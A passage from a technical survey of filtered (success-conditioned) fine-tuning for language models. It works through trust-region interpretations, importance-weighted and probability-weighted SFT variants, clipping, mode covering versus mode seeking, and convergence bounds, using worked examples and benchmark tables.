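Kruszewski and colleagues prove that π* converges to π₊ as β approaches zero. Filtering is therefore the limit of KL-penalized training as the penalty vanishes, and how far the model moves depends on the pass rate rather than on a coefficient. The difference from training with a fixed β is largest on hard prompts. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, an exact filtered round moves the model 3.00 nats and raises the pass rate to 100%, while β = 1 moves it 0.04 nats and raises the pass rate to 12.5%.

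Roboticists used exponential weights well before language-model researchers did. Relative entropy policy search, which Jan Peters and colleagues published in 2010, caps the relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) between old and new behaviour. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), or MPO, also uses a cap, because rewards and KL divergences have no common scale, which makes a penalty coefficient hard to choose. The cap then determines β. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) finds β by solving a convex optimization problem, and *V-MPO* (2019) tunes it during training in a similar way. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) has the developer choose β. It replaces the reward with the advantage, which is how far the return exceeded the expected return from that state.

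*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models using exponential weights computed from a learned reward model. Its method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), gives each response the weight exp(r/β)/Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) makes the weights for each prompt average 1 under π₀, so all prompts count equally. With 0/1 rewards and β near zero, VAR becomes the version of filtered fine-tuning that averages the kept samples within each prompt.

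Z(x) is an average over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. Du and colleagues estimate it from the responses in the current training batch, most of which answer other prompts. This relies on the strong assumption that the batch covers the possible responses uniformly, but an error in Z(x) changes only how much a prompt counts, not its target. On tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, VAR scored 7.16% higher on average than direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It also converged more than five times as fast as GRPO.

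### A chi-squared limit on single actions

The KL result treats a whole output as one action, so it has little bearing on a model that can only shift probability between broader choices, such as the model with three strategies. For that model, the closest policy to π₀ that always passes uses strategy C every time, and its KL divergence from π₀ is log 50 = 3.91 nats. One round falls far short of that policy, raising C's share only from 2% to 3.6%.

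Russo identifies the problem that the round does solve. It uses the **chi-squared divergence**, which is the variance of the probability ratio between two policies:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(a) · (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)².

Let s(a) be the success rate of action a, and p the average success rate under π₀. Switching from π₀ to any policy π changes the success rate by

gain = Σ π₀(a) · (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1) · (s(a) − p).

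By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ²(π‖π₀) times the standard deviation of s across the old policy's actions, with equality if the two bracketed factors are proportional. They are proportional for an exact filtered round, because the new probability of each action is the old one times s(a)/p, which makes the first factor (s(a) − p)/p. So no other policy within the same chi-squared distance of the old one succeeds more often.

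The round therefore solves a trust-region problem: it finds the best policy within a fixed distance of the current one. In most trust-region algorithms, the developer chooses the distance. Here it equals the variance of s, divided by p², which Russo calls **action-influence**. Action-influence is large if the choice of action makes a big difference to success, and zero if every action works equally well. The relative gain in success and the chi-squared distance both equal the action-influence, which is 0.0216 in the three-strategy model.

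| Strategy | Old probability | New ÷ old probability, minus 1 | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.088 | 0.0046 |
| B | 0.38 | +0.095 | 0.0034 |
| C | 0.02 | +0.825 | 0.0136 |
| Total | | | 0.0216 |

Success rises from 0.548 to 0.560, a relative gain of 2.16%, which equals the variance divided by the square of the initial success rate (0.0065 / 0.548² = 0.0216). C accounts for almost two thirds of both the distance and the gain, although the model used it in only one attempt in fifty.

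For a sequence of actions, such as the tokens of an output, the three quantities are equal at every step if we measure the gain from changing that step alone. Russo's trust-region problem combines the steps by weighting each state by how often successful outputs pass through it.

The limit can be much stricter than necessary, which is why Russo describes the method as conservative. In the three-strategy model, a step about 11 times as long in the same direction would raise success to 68% before A's probability reached zero. An exact round may leave the policy almost unchanged, but it does not make it worse.

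Russo illustrates this with two levers that have success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that pulls them equally often succeeds half the time, and its action-influence is 0.0001. After one exact round, it pulls the better lever with probability 0.505, and its success rate rises to 0.50005. The gain is 1% of the possible improvement, and collecting more data would not increase it.

Russo suggests using the chi-squared distance as a diagnostic. It should predict the improvement, and developers can compute it from the two models' next-token probabilities along successful outputs, without sampling or grading anything new. But the prediction relies on an exact fit. A network that has memorized its training data has moved a long way, though not necessarily towards a better policy. How well the diagnostic works in large training runs is an open question.

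### Rare actions and common ones

A chi-squared limit is strict about rare actions because it divides each squared change in probability by the action's old probability. Russo shows that if π₀ takes an action with small probability δ, a policy within a fixed chi-squared distance can take it with probability at most proportional to √δ. Within a fixed KL(π‖π₀), the maximum is proportional to 1/log(1/δ), which is far larger when δ is small. For a one-in-a-million action and a distance of 1, the maximum is about 0.1% under chi-squared and about 9.5% under KL.

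An actual round raises a rare action's probability even less, because it can multiply any probability by at most 1/p, where p is the policy's average success rate. If the policy succeeds half the time, an action that always succeeds but has a one-in-a-million probability rises to two in a million.

Dropping a common action adds much less to the chi-squared distance than jumping to a rare one. If π₀ chooses between three actions with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, moving all the probability to one of the two common actions gives a distance of only 1.04. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, would rule this move out because it limits KL(π₀‖π), which is infinite if the new policy drops an action completely. The chi-squared limit therefore protects against sudden jumps to unfamiliar behaviour but does little to prevent a loss of variety.

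### How the KL and chi-squared results fit together

In the three-strategy model, the distance for the same round is 0.60 nats in KL and 0.0216 in chi-squared. The figures differ mostly because they treat different things as actions. The KL figure covers every change to the distribution of whole outputs, while the chi-squared figure covers only the choice of strategy.

This is easy to check with KL divergence, because the divergence between two distributions over whole outputs splits into a part for differences in the choice of strategy and a part for differences within each strategy.

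| Change | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Choosing the strategies in new proportions | 0.0095 |
| Avoiding the failed attempts within A | 0.3795 |
| Avoiding the failed attempts within B | 0.2125 |
| Avoiding the failed attempts within C | 0 |
| Total, equal to log(1/0.548) | 0.6015 |

More than 98% of the distance to π₊ comes from avoiding, within a strategy, the attempts that would fail. The three-strategy model rules out this kind of learning by assumption, so it can make only the first change in the table.

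Russo's identity also holds for whole outputs. Each output then has a success rate of 0 or 1, and the action-influence and the chi-squared distance both equal 1/p − 1, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.548 this is 0.82, the relative gain from 0.548 to 1. For whole outputs, π₊ is both the closest policy that always passes and the best policy within its chi-squared distance.

The choice of divergence matters when actions succeed only some of the time. The best policy within a fixed KL(π‖π₀) weights each action by an exponential of its success rate, whereas filtering weights it by the success rate itself. For small changes the results are almost the same: an exponential update that moved the three strategies by the same 0.0095 nats would also raise success to 0.560. The methods can differ greatly on rare actions, because exponential weights with a small β can multiply a probability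 by much more than 1/p, the limit for filtering.

### Why one exact round would be enough

An exact token-level round raises the pass rate to 100% if the checker is deterministic, because the changes at individual tokens multiply together to give π₊.

Suppose a model has a 0.25 chance of passing when it starts to answer. Its first step raises the chance to 0.5, its second raises it to 0.8, and its last completes a correct answer, which raises it to 1. A round of filtered fine-tuning makes the first step 0.5/0.25 = 2 times as likely, the second 1.6 times and the last 1.25 times. The whole output therefore becomes 2 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 4 times as likely, which equals 1/0.25. Every other passing output also becomes four times as likely. A failing output contains a step at which the chance of success falls to zero, so its new probability is zero.

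Many small changes add up to a complete solution, even on a prompt with a pass rate of one in a million, where π₊ is 13.8 nats away. Once the model reaches π₊, a second round would change nothing because every output would already pass. The argument fails only when the pass rate is exactly zero, because there is then no successful output to imitate.

The two levers behave differently because luck enters after the agent has acted. No choice of lever can prevent a failed pull. A language model faces the same difficulty if its result depends on a simulated user, an unreliable tool or a grader that gives inconsistent verdicts. In those cases some failures would remain even after an exact fit. With a deterministic checker and no outside randomness, the remaining failures must have other causes:

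- **Sampling.** The batch may contain few or no successes for a prompt, so it represents π₊ poorly.
- **Fitting.** The network may be unable to represent π₊, or training may stop before reaching it.
- **Generalization.** Developers usually care about prompts that the model did not train on.

Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments show how large the shortfall can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and tested it on 200 other problems. One version minimized KL(π₊‖π), the same divergence as filtered fine-tuning, but drew new samples throughout training instead of using a fixed set. Its success rate on the test problems rose from 55.3% to 61.8%.

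Other versions had the same target, π₊, but used different divergences to measure the mismatch, and the most accurate reached 72.2%. If the network could match π₊ perfectly, the choice of divergence would make no difference on the training problems. The ten-point gap therefore suggests that imperfect fitting accounts for a good part of the shortfall, although test scores alone are not enough to distinguish its effect from that of poor generalization.

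## Training many steps on one filtered dataset

One round of filtered fine-tuning can take hundreds or thousands of gradient steps on the same kept samples, and the model moves away from π₀, the policy that generated them, as it trains. Whether this shift needs correcting depends on the goal of the later steps.

### The first step and the later ones

Write ℓ(π) for the average of −log π(y|x) over the kept outputs. Keeping only the successes has the same effect as weighting every sampled output by r/p, where p is the pass rate of π₀, so

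−∇ℓ(π) = (1/p) · E₀[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ].

Before the first step, π equals π₀, so E₀[r ∇ log π] is the policy gradient. This is why fine-tuning begins with a policy-gradient step divided by the pass rate, as Russo showed. If developers drew fresh samples after every step, filtered fine-tuning would be REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a different step size.

After the first step, the fine-tuning gradient is no longer proportional to the policy gradient. If the model with three strategies has one adjustable score per strategy and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, the fine-tuning gradient for C's score starts at 0.0165, which is the policy gradient of 0.0090 divided by the pass rate of 0.548. Fine-tuning then raises C's share from 2% towards 3.6%, its share of the kept samples, where the fine-tuning gradient is zero. At that point the policy gradient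 has grown to 0.0161, because C is still much better than average and the model uses it more often.

The later steps therefore move the model toward a fixed target, the success-conditioned policy π₊. Russo argues that the kept samples do not go stale during a round, because their purpose is to define π₊, not to estimate the gradient of the changing model. More steps on them bring the model closer to π₊. On this view no correction is necessary, and a developer who wants to go beyond π₊ should collect a new batch.

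### How the bound loosens

Qin and Springenberg start from the lower bound B(π) on expected reward and reach a different conclusion. The bound comes from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio π/π₀, so the distance between the true objective and the bound is

J(π) − B(π) = E₀[ r · (u − 1 − log u) ].

The expression in brackets is 0 when u = 1, 0.02 when training has made an output 1.2 times as likely, 0.31 when it is twice as likely, and 6.7 when it is ten times as likely. It also grows without limit as u approaches 0, so the bound heavily penalizes a model that almost stops producing an output that once passed.

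In the three-strategy model, the bound is still fairly accurate at π₊, where it gives 0.553 and the true success rate is 0.560. But for a policy that uses C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the bound gives −0.22 and the true success rate is 0.91. The bound is so low because A and B supplied 528 of the 548 kept samples, and this policy makes both much less likely. More fine-tuning on the old samples would pull such a policy back towards π₊ and lower its success rate.

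When a deterministic checker grades the text, a policy that matched π₊ exactly would already pass every time. A tighter bound can therefore help only by changing which imperfect policy training produces.

### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by letting it follow the model. They bring in a second distribution q and apply the same inequality to π/q:

J(π) ≥ E₀[ (q(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) · r(x, y) · (1 + log(π(y|x)/q(y|x))) ].

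This bound touches J at π = q instead of at π₀. Training is still fine-tuning on the kept outputs, but each output is now weighted by q(y|x)/π₀(y|x). The method, called importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), uses a slightly out-of-date copy of the model as q and refreshes it during training. If q were always the current model and samples were unlimited, every step would follow the exact policy gradient.

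The test case is the pair of levers with success rates of 0.5 and 1. Plain fine-tuning stops when the policy pulls the better lever two thirds of the time. With iw-SFT and exact fits, each refresh of q doubles the odds of the better lever again, as a new round of sampling would, until the policy pulls nothing else. The kept samples alone could not justify these further updates, since a lever can appear often among them because it works well or because π₀ pulled it often. Dividing by π₀ distinguishes the two cases, and so recovers some information about the discarded failures.

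Repeated refreshes make training noisier. In the three-strategy model, ten refreshes would raise C's share to 87% and the success rate to 95% without any new samples. But C supplied only 20 of the 548 kept samples, and those 20 would carry 92% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, would fall from 548 to about 23. Refreshes also amplify chance differences. If two levers were equally good, but 52 of 100 kept pulls happened to use the left one, repeated refreshes would lead to a policy that always pulls left.

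Long outputs make the weights far more extreme. If training makes each token of a 500-token solution 2% more likely, the ratio for the whole solution is about 20,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip each token's ratio (to between 0.2 and 1.8 for language models) and damp the combined weight. These changes loosen the bound but make training steadier.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with weights on 1,000 curated reasoning traces and compared the result with an existing model trained from the same checkpoint on the same traces without weights. The weighted model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the unweighted model scored 56.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on the easier MATH-500 problems the models were level. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is a difference of three problems.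 Xiong and colleagues excluded AIME 2024 from their own comparisons because its results were too noisy.

The experiment also departs from the theory by using the starting checkpoint in place of π₀, because the traces came from a Gemini model whose probabilities were unavailable. Every weight therefore starts at 1, and later weights measure how much more likely training has made each trace. A trace that the model learns easily gains weight whether or not it is a better solution.

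In robot control, Qin and Springenberg could estimate π₀ by fitting a policy to all the data, including the poor attempts. On six simulated locomotion datasets, adding importance weights raised one score from 66.2 to 75.8 and changed the others by less than two points.

Later papers used iw-SFT as a baseline, with mixed results. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They also trained the smaller Qwen model on its own filtered samples, drawing four responses to each of 100,000 questions and keeping the correct ones, about 140,000. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with their own method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), in the last column.

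| Model | Plain fine-tuning | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.24 | 2.26 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.33 | 6.87 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 9.82 | 14.81 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.01 | 30.28 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.62 | 39.60 | 37.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, own filtered samples | 23.97 | 31.86 | 35.43 |

Here iw-SFT beats plain fine-tuning in five of the six rows, often by a lot. But Wu and colleagues ran it with the settings from its original paper, except that they trained for a single epoch. They therefore used a lower learning rate and a much smaller batch than for plain fine-tuning, so the importance weights may not explain the whole improvement.

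The advantage disappears outside mathematics. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, and iw-SFT averaged 33.0% compared with 33.4% for plain fine-tuning. For code, the averages were 25.7% and 26.4%.

### Weighting tokens by their current probability

DFT starts from a property of the ordinary training loss. The gradient of −log p, where p is the model's probability for the next training token, is −∇p/p. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 therefore has its gradient multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and encourages the model to memorize unlikely tokens. They cancel the factor by multiplying each token's loss by p, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient:

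DFT loss = −Σ pₜ log pₜ, with the first pₜ held constant.

The gradient is then −∇p, so DFT maximizes the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. It requires changing one line of code and needs no second model, and in Zhu, Su and colleagues' measurements it used no more time or memory than plain fine-tuning.

On the small Qwen model's filtered samples, DFT scored 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for plain fine-tuning and 32.0% for GRPO. The gain depends on weighting individual tokens. On the data with worked solutions, Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability of the whole sequence. Accuracy was 15.8%, no better than the 15.9% before fine-tuning, because whole-sequence probabilities are so small that they leave almost no training signal. Weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.6%.

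Zhu, Su and colleagues relate DFT to the importance-weighted bound by showing that weighting whole outputs by their current probability corresponds to a particular choice of q. They prove that the resulting bound is tighter than the plain one whenever those probabilities differ. This only weakly explains DFT's success, because it applies to the whole-output version, which barely improved on the untrained model in Wu and colleagues' test.

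DFT also doesn't divide its weight by π₀. For samples the model has just drawn from itself, every importance weight is 1, but DFT still gives likelier tokens more weight. Those tokens already appear more often in the data, so DFT in effect counts their probability twice.

*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT keeps sharpening the next-token distribution until all the probability is on the most common token in the data.

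In the three-strategy model, suppose the first token determines the strategy. A is the most common strategy in the kept samples, at 55%, so DFT would end up using A every time. The success rate would fall to 50%, from 54.8% for the model that generated the samples. With accurate weights and unlimited samples, iw-SFT would end up using C every time and always succeed. In practice, training stops long before either limit, and Wu and colleagues trained for one epoch.

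DFT's pull towards the model's existing preferences helps when those preferences are mostly right. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from search engine users, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that when a model lacks a fact, it assigns the correct answer a low probability, so DFT gives that answer little weight. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in controlled synthetic tasks. DFT can beat plain fine-tuning when the examples are too hard for the size of the dataset, but its preference for easy tokens limits how well it fits highly complex data.

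Several 2026 methods change how the weight varies across tokens. *GFT* (2026) uses DFT's weight only for tokens below a probability threshold and gives the rest a weight of 1. *InfoSFT* (2026) gives most weight to tokens of middling probability, since training on very unlikely tokens disrupts what the model has already learned and training on very likely ones adds little. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) also favours the middle range, but defines it by the gap between the training token's score and the highest score among the other tokens.

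*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to problems the model often fails. It weights each expert solution by 1 minus the model's current pass rate on that problem, estimated from two fresh attempts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 79.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.4% after plain fine-tuning. Random weights with the same average did worse on a smaller model, so the gain does not come simply from taking smaller steps. These results don't contradict those for DFT, because DFT weights tokens within a solution and this method weights whole problems. But they do show that a method can improve on equal weights without favouring what the model already does well.

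### Anchoring the model

Zhu, Su and colleagues blame DFT's failures on drift. As the model concentrates on the outputs it already finds likely, their weights grow, and training depends on a shrinking part of the dataset. In the medical experiments, DFT moved the model much further from its starting point in KL divergence than plain fine-tuning did. Their method, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), adds a penalty for this:

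ASFT loss = DFT loss + λ · KL(π_base‖π),

where π_base is the model before fine-tuning, the KL divergence is averaged over positions in the text, and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. With the arguments in this order, the penalty is large if the new model abandons tokens that the base model considered plausible. The opposite order worked less well.

This mainly takes extra memory, because the base model has to stay loaded during training. A version that uses less memory trains low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to frozen weights, and recovers the base model by switching them off. The table shows costs and average accuracy on the medical benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

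| Method | Training time (hours) | Memory (GB) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.52 | 39 | 33.0 |
| DFT | 0.52 | 39 | 26.0 |
| iw-SFT | 8.29 | 100 | 33.0 |
| ASFT | 0.65 | 88 | 42.0 |
| ASFT with adapters | 0.59 | 41 | 39.5 |
| GRPO | 51.24 | 484 | 32.5 |
| DAPO | 21.60 | 488 | 42.3 |

The sixteenfold slowdown for iw-SFT probably comes more from the implementation than from the method, since ASFT also runs a second model and takes only 24% longer than plain fine-tuning. Small differences in accuracy mean little, because the paper's tables list plain fine-tuning at 33.0%, 33.4% and 33.4%, and DFT at either 26.0% or 29.2%, for what appears to be the same experiment.

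ASFT's lead on the medical questions is much larger than these discrepancies, but drift does not fully explain it. Adding the KL penalty to plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 31.0%, so staying close to the base model was not enough without DFT's weights. DFT's weakness also depended on the amount of data. With 100,000 medical examples instead of 10,000, it reached 38.1%, compared with 35.7% for plain fine-tuning and 40.0% for ASFT. The KL penalty made less difference in mathematics, where ASFT led DFT by one point with 10,000 examples, trailed it slightly with 30,000 and led by about four points with 100,000.

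### Clipping the ratio

Clipping limits how far each token can move before training stops pushing it. Xiong and colleagues apply it to RAFT in a variant called RAFT++. Let s be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the samples. For every token in a kept response, RAFT++ maximizes

min(s, 1 + ε),

where ε is typically 0.2. The gradient is s · ∇ log π while s is below 1.2 and zero above it, so a token that has become 20% more likely gets no further push until the next batch. The ratio covers one token at a time and ignores changes in the probability of the text before it. This avoids the enormous products that come with whole outputs, but it makes the correction only approximate.

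On three mathematics benchmarks, RAFT++ raised average accuracy from 52.3% to 56.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 25.9% to 27.6% for LLaMA-3.2-3B. When Xiong and colleagues trained the Qwen model with the importance ratios but without clipping, it earned less reward during training than with plain RAFT. Earlier researchers had concluded that clipping was unnecessary because the ratios rarely get large enough to trigger it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these rare cases matter because a few unbounded updates can destabilize training.

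The form of the gradient supports this explanation. In plain fine-tuning, a token's log-probability has the same weight however much the token's probability has changed. With unclipped ratios, the weight grows or shrinks in proportion to the token's probability, so a token that has become three times as likely gets three times the weight. Early changes therefore reinforce themselves. Clipping stops this for tokens that have gained probability, but tokens that have lost probability still get a weaker upward push than in plain fine-tuning.

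*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same clipped objective on a fixed set of reasoning traces from another model. The denominator of s comes from a recent copy of the model in training. That copy did not generate the data, so s is no longer a true importance weight, and the paper presents the objective mainly as a way to prevent large changes. Because the copy is refreshed repeatedly, clipping limits how quickly the model changes but not the total change. Keeping the initial model in the denominator throughout limited how much the model could learn from the data.

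They trained two models on mathematics and tested them both on mathematics and on other subjects.

| Model | Method | Mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | 38.0 | 59.9 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 48.0 | 57.9 |
| | Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Before training | 20.1 | 52.7 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| | Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 |

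Models trained with clipping scored about one point lower in mathematics than those trained with plain fine-tuning, but kept much more of their other abilities. The largest difference was in following instructions, where plain fine-tuning cut the Llama model's score from 78.1% to 33.5% and Proximal SFT cut it to 69.8%. Adding an ordinary KL penalty to plain fine-tuning did not have this benefit. A short period of plain fine-tuning before the clipped training raised the mathematics scores slightly above those of plain fine-tuning alone, but removed most of the protection for instruction-following.

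Proximal SFT also needs more steps. The Qwen model reached its best mathematics score after about 1,300 steps, compared with 700 for plain fine-tuning. When the samples come from the model itself, a developer could use that extra computation on a fresh batch instead.

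## Fitting and repeating: how the model covers, then narrows

Each round starts from the latest model with a fresh batch, and the effects of the rounds multiply. A single fit spreads the model over everything the filter kept, including mediocre strategies, but repeated rounds concentrate it on whatever succeeds most often. Whether filtered fine-tuning counts as mode seeking therefore depends on whether one means a single fit or the whole sequence.

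### One fit covers whatever passed

A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates its probability, such as one of two common ways to solve a problem. Fitting the kept samples minimizes KL(π₊‖π), which is an average over the success-conditioned policy π₊, so it penalizes the new model π for giving too little probability to outputs that passed. If π₊ gives an output a probability of 10% and π gives it 0.1%, that output alone adds 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 nats. Minimizing this divergence is **mode covering**, because π has to put some probability on every mode of π₊.

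The opposite order, KL(π‖π₊), is an average over the new model's own outputs. It is infinite if the model can produce an output that has zero probability under π₊, but it stays small when the model leaves out some good outputs. If π₊ splits its probability equally between two passing answers, a model that always gives one of them has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats. Minimizing this divergence is **mode seeking**.

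If the model can represent π₊ exactly, both divergences reach zero there, so they lead to different results only when the model is too simple to match it. Neumann (2011), in *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, showed that reward-weighted regression and the related method PoWER both use the mode-covering order, and that this can be a disadvantage for robots with Gaussian policies.

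Suppose a robot can avoid an obstacle by steering two metres to the left or right. Its successful attempts form two equal clusters, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. A bell curve fitted to them by maximum likelihood is centred on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 2.06 metres. It places 37% of attempts within a metre of the obstacle's centre, compared with only 2% of the successful attempts. With a mode-seeking fit, the robot would steer to one side and nearly always succeed.

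Neumann compared the two fits on a simulated cannon that had to hit targets at different distances in varying wind. Several combinations of angle and speed hit the same target, so the good solutions formed separate regions. The mode-seeking version learned faster and ended with a better policy. However, it has no closed-form solution for most distributions, and it may settle on an inferior mode, although Neumann did not see this in the experiments. When the target has a single peak, the two fits are almost the same.

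Language models are much more flexible than bell curves. Suppose the correct answers to a prompt are "red blue" and "blue red". A model that chose each word independently would cover both answers by giving each colour a probability of one half in each position, but half its outputs would then be "red red" or "blue blue", which are wrong. A language model chooses the second word based on the first, so it can produce both correct answers without these mixtures. Averaging should be a problem mainly for models too small to avoid mixing two plans over a long solution.

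### Policy gradients use the opposite order

Policy-gradient methods with a KL penalty are mode seeking in this sense. Their objective can be rewritten in terms of its best policy π*, which weights π₀ by exp(r/β):

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*),

where Z, the normalizing constant of π*, does not depend on π. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing KL(π‖π*). *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) makes the same comparison between V-MPO, which fits a policy by weighted maximum likelihood, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with a KL penalty. If the target has several modes and the policy cannot represent them all, V-MPO spreads out and PPO tends to pick one.

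In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety they see under GRPO to mode seeking. They add a second term to the GRPO loss that pulls the model's relative probabilities for the answers in each sampled group towards proportions set by the exponentials of the rewards. They tested this method on combinatorial problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. Its average solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and on versions with images it was 43.1%, compared with 38.4%.

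These gains are only weak evidence about the order of the KL divergence, because Li and colleagues replaced the mode-covering KL with a squared error for numerical stability and also adjusted the probabilities for length. The order also cannot be the whole explanation, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach π* under either divergence, and π* keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always passes has the same expected reward, however varied its answers, so the objective neither favours narrowing nor prevents it.

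### Repeated rounds multiply the success rates

An exact round multiplies each action's probability by its success rate s(a) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the success rates stay fixed, as in the model with three strategies, k rounds give

πₖ(a) = π₀(a) · s(a)ᵏ / Σ π₀(b) · s(b)ᵏ,

where the sum runs over all actions b.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Success rate | Chance that two attempts use different strategies |
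|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 42% | 4% | 56.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 42% | 46% | 11% | 60.3% | 59% |
| 6 | 20% | 38% | 42% | 75.0% | 64% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 87% | 94.7% | 23% |

A strategy gains probability only while its success rate exceeds the current average. B, with a success rate of 0.6, gains for three rounds, until the average passes 0.6, and then declines. Variety also rises at first, because probability moves away from the dominant strategy A. It peaks after five rounds, when two attempts differ 65% of the time, and falls sharply once C takes over. A developer who measured variety only in the early rounds would conclude that the procedure increases it.

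The formula for πₖ has the same form as π*, with log s(a) in place of the reward and 1/k in place of β. After k exact rounds, the policy is therefore the one that maximizes

E[log s(a)] − (1/k) · KL(π‖π₀), with a drawn from π.

This is the average of the actions' log success rates, which differs from the log of the policy's overall pass rate. Each round weakens the implicit penalty, whose coefficient is 1 after one round and 0.1 after ten, so stopping early has the same effect as choosing a stronger penalty.

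Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a close parallel in image generation in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Services such as Midjourney show users several images and let them pick one, and the chosen images can end up in later training sets. In their analysis, a user sees K images and picks each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If K is large, t rounds of retraining on the chosen images are equivalent to maximizing reward with a KL coefficient of 1/t. If K is small, the image model changes less, because one round can make an image at most K times as likely. Filtering has the same kind of limit, since one round can make a sample more likely by at most a factor of the inverse of the pass rate.

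*Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) describes the best policy under the RWR objective as one that puts all its probability on a single sequence with the highest reward. This is consistent with the mode-covering result, because it describes the end point of many rounds, while mode covering describes each fit along the way. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is equally good under the objective.

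For sequences of actions, success rates rise from round to round, because an early choice becomes more valuable as the policy gets better at the steps that follow. Brun and Sun show that an action's probability after k rounds is its original probability times the product of its success rates in each round, rescaled as before. For text with a deterministic checker, one exact token-level round is enough, so this compounding matters only because real fits are inexact.

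### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Two groups have proved that exact rounds converge to the best policy. They make different assumptions, mainly about zero rewards and actions that the starting policy never takes.

| | Štrupl and colleagues | Brun and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Strictly positive | From 0 to 1, with some chance of reward from every state |
| States and actions | Finite or continuous | Finite |
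| Starting policy | Gives every action some probability | May leave actions out |
| Limit | An optimal policy | The best policy that uses only the starting policy's actions |
| Speed | Eventually geometric if finite, possibly slower if continuous | Explicit bounds for one-step and discounted problems |

Štrupl and colleagues prove that with finite states and actions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The factor approaches 1 as the second-best action approaches the best. They do not determine how many rounds pass before this rate applies, which Brun and Sun try to do.

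For one-step problems, let D be the starting probability of the best actions and E the success rate of the best action divided by that of the second best. Brun and Sun prove that the policy is within ε of the best success rate after

k ≥ log((1 − D)/(D · ε)) / log E

rounds. In the three-strategy model D is 0.02 and E is 1/0.6, so 14 rounds are enough to come within five percentage points of perfect success. The true number is 11.

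The bound becomes very large when two actions are almost equally good. With Russo's levers, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, a policy that starts with equal probabilities needs 110 exact rounds before it pulls the better lever nine times out of ten. Slow progress does little harm here, because the levers barely differ. A second bound by Brun and Sun, log(1/D)/ε, accounts for this by leaving out E. For D = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, it guarantees success after 79 rounds, however close the second-best action is to the best.

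For longer problems in which later rewards count for less, the bound is proportional to 1/εᵖ, where p depends on the problem and can be very large. Suppose rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step, and the best action in the least promising state starts out worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula then gives p ≈ 98, which makes the bound far too loose to predict training time. Brun and Sun present their rates as worst cases and note that typical problems may converge faster. Štrupl and colleagues ran exact updates on a small grid world in which an agent had to walk through four rooms to a goal, and the policy converged smoothly from 100 random starting points.

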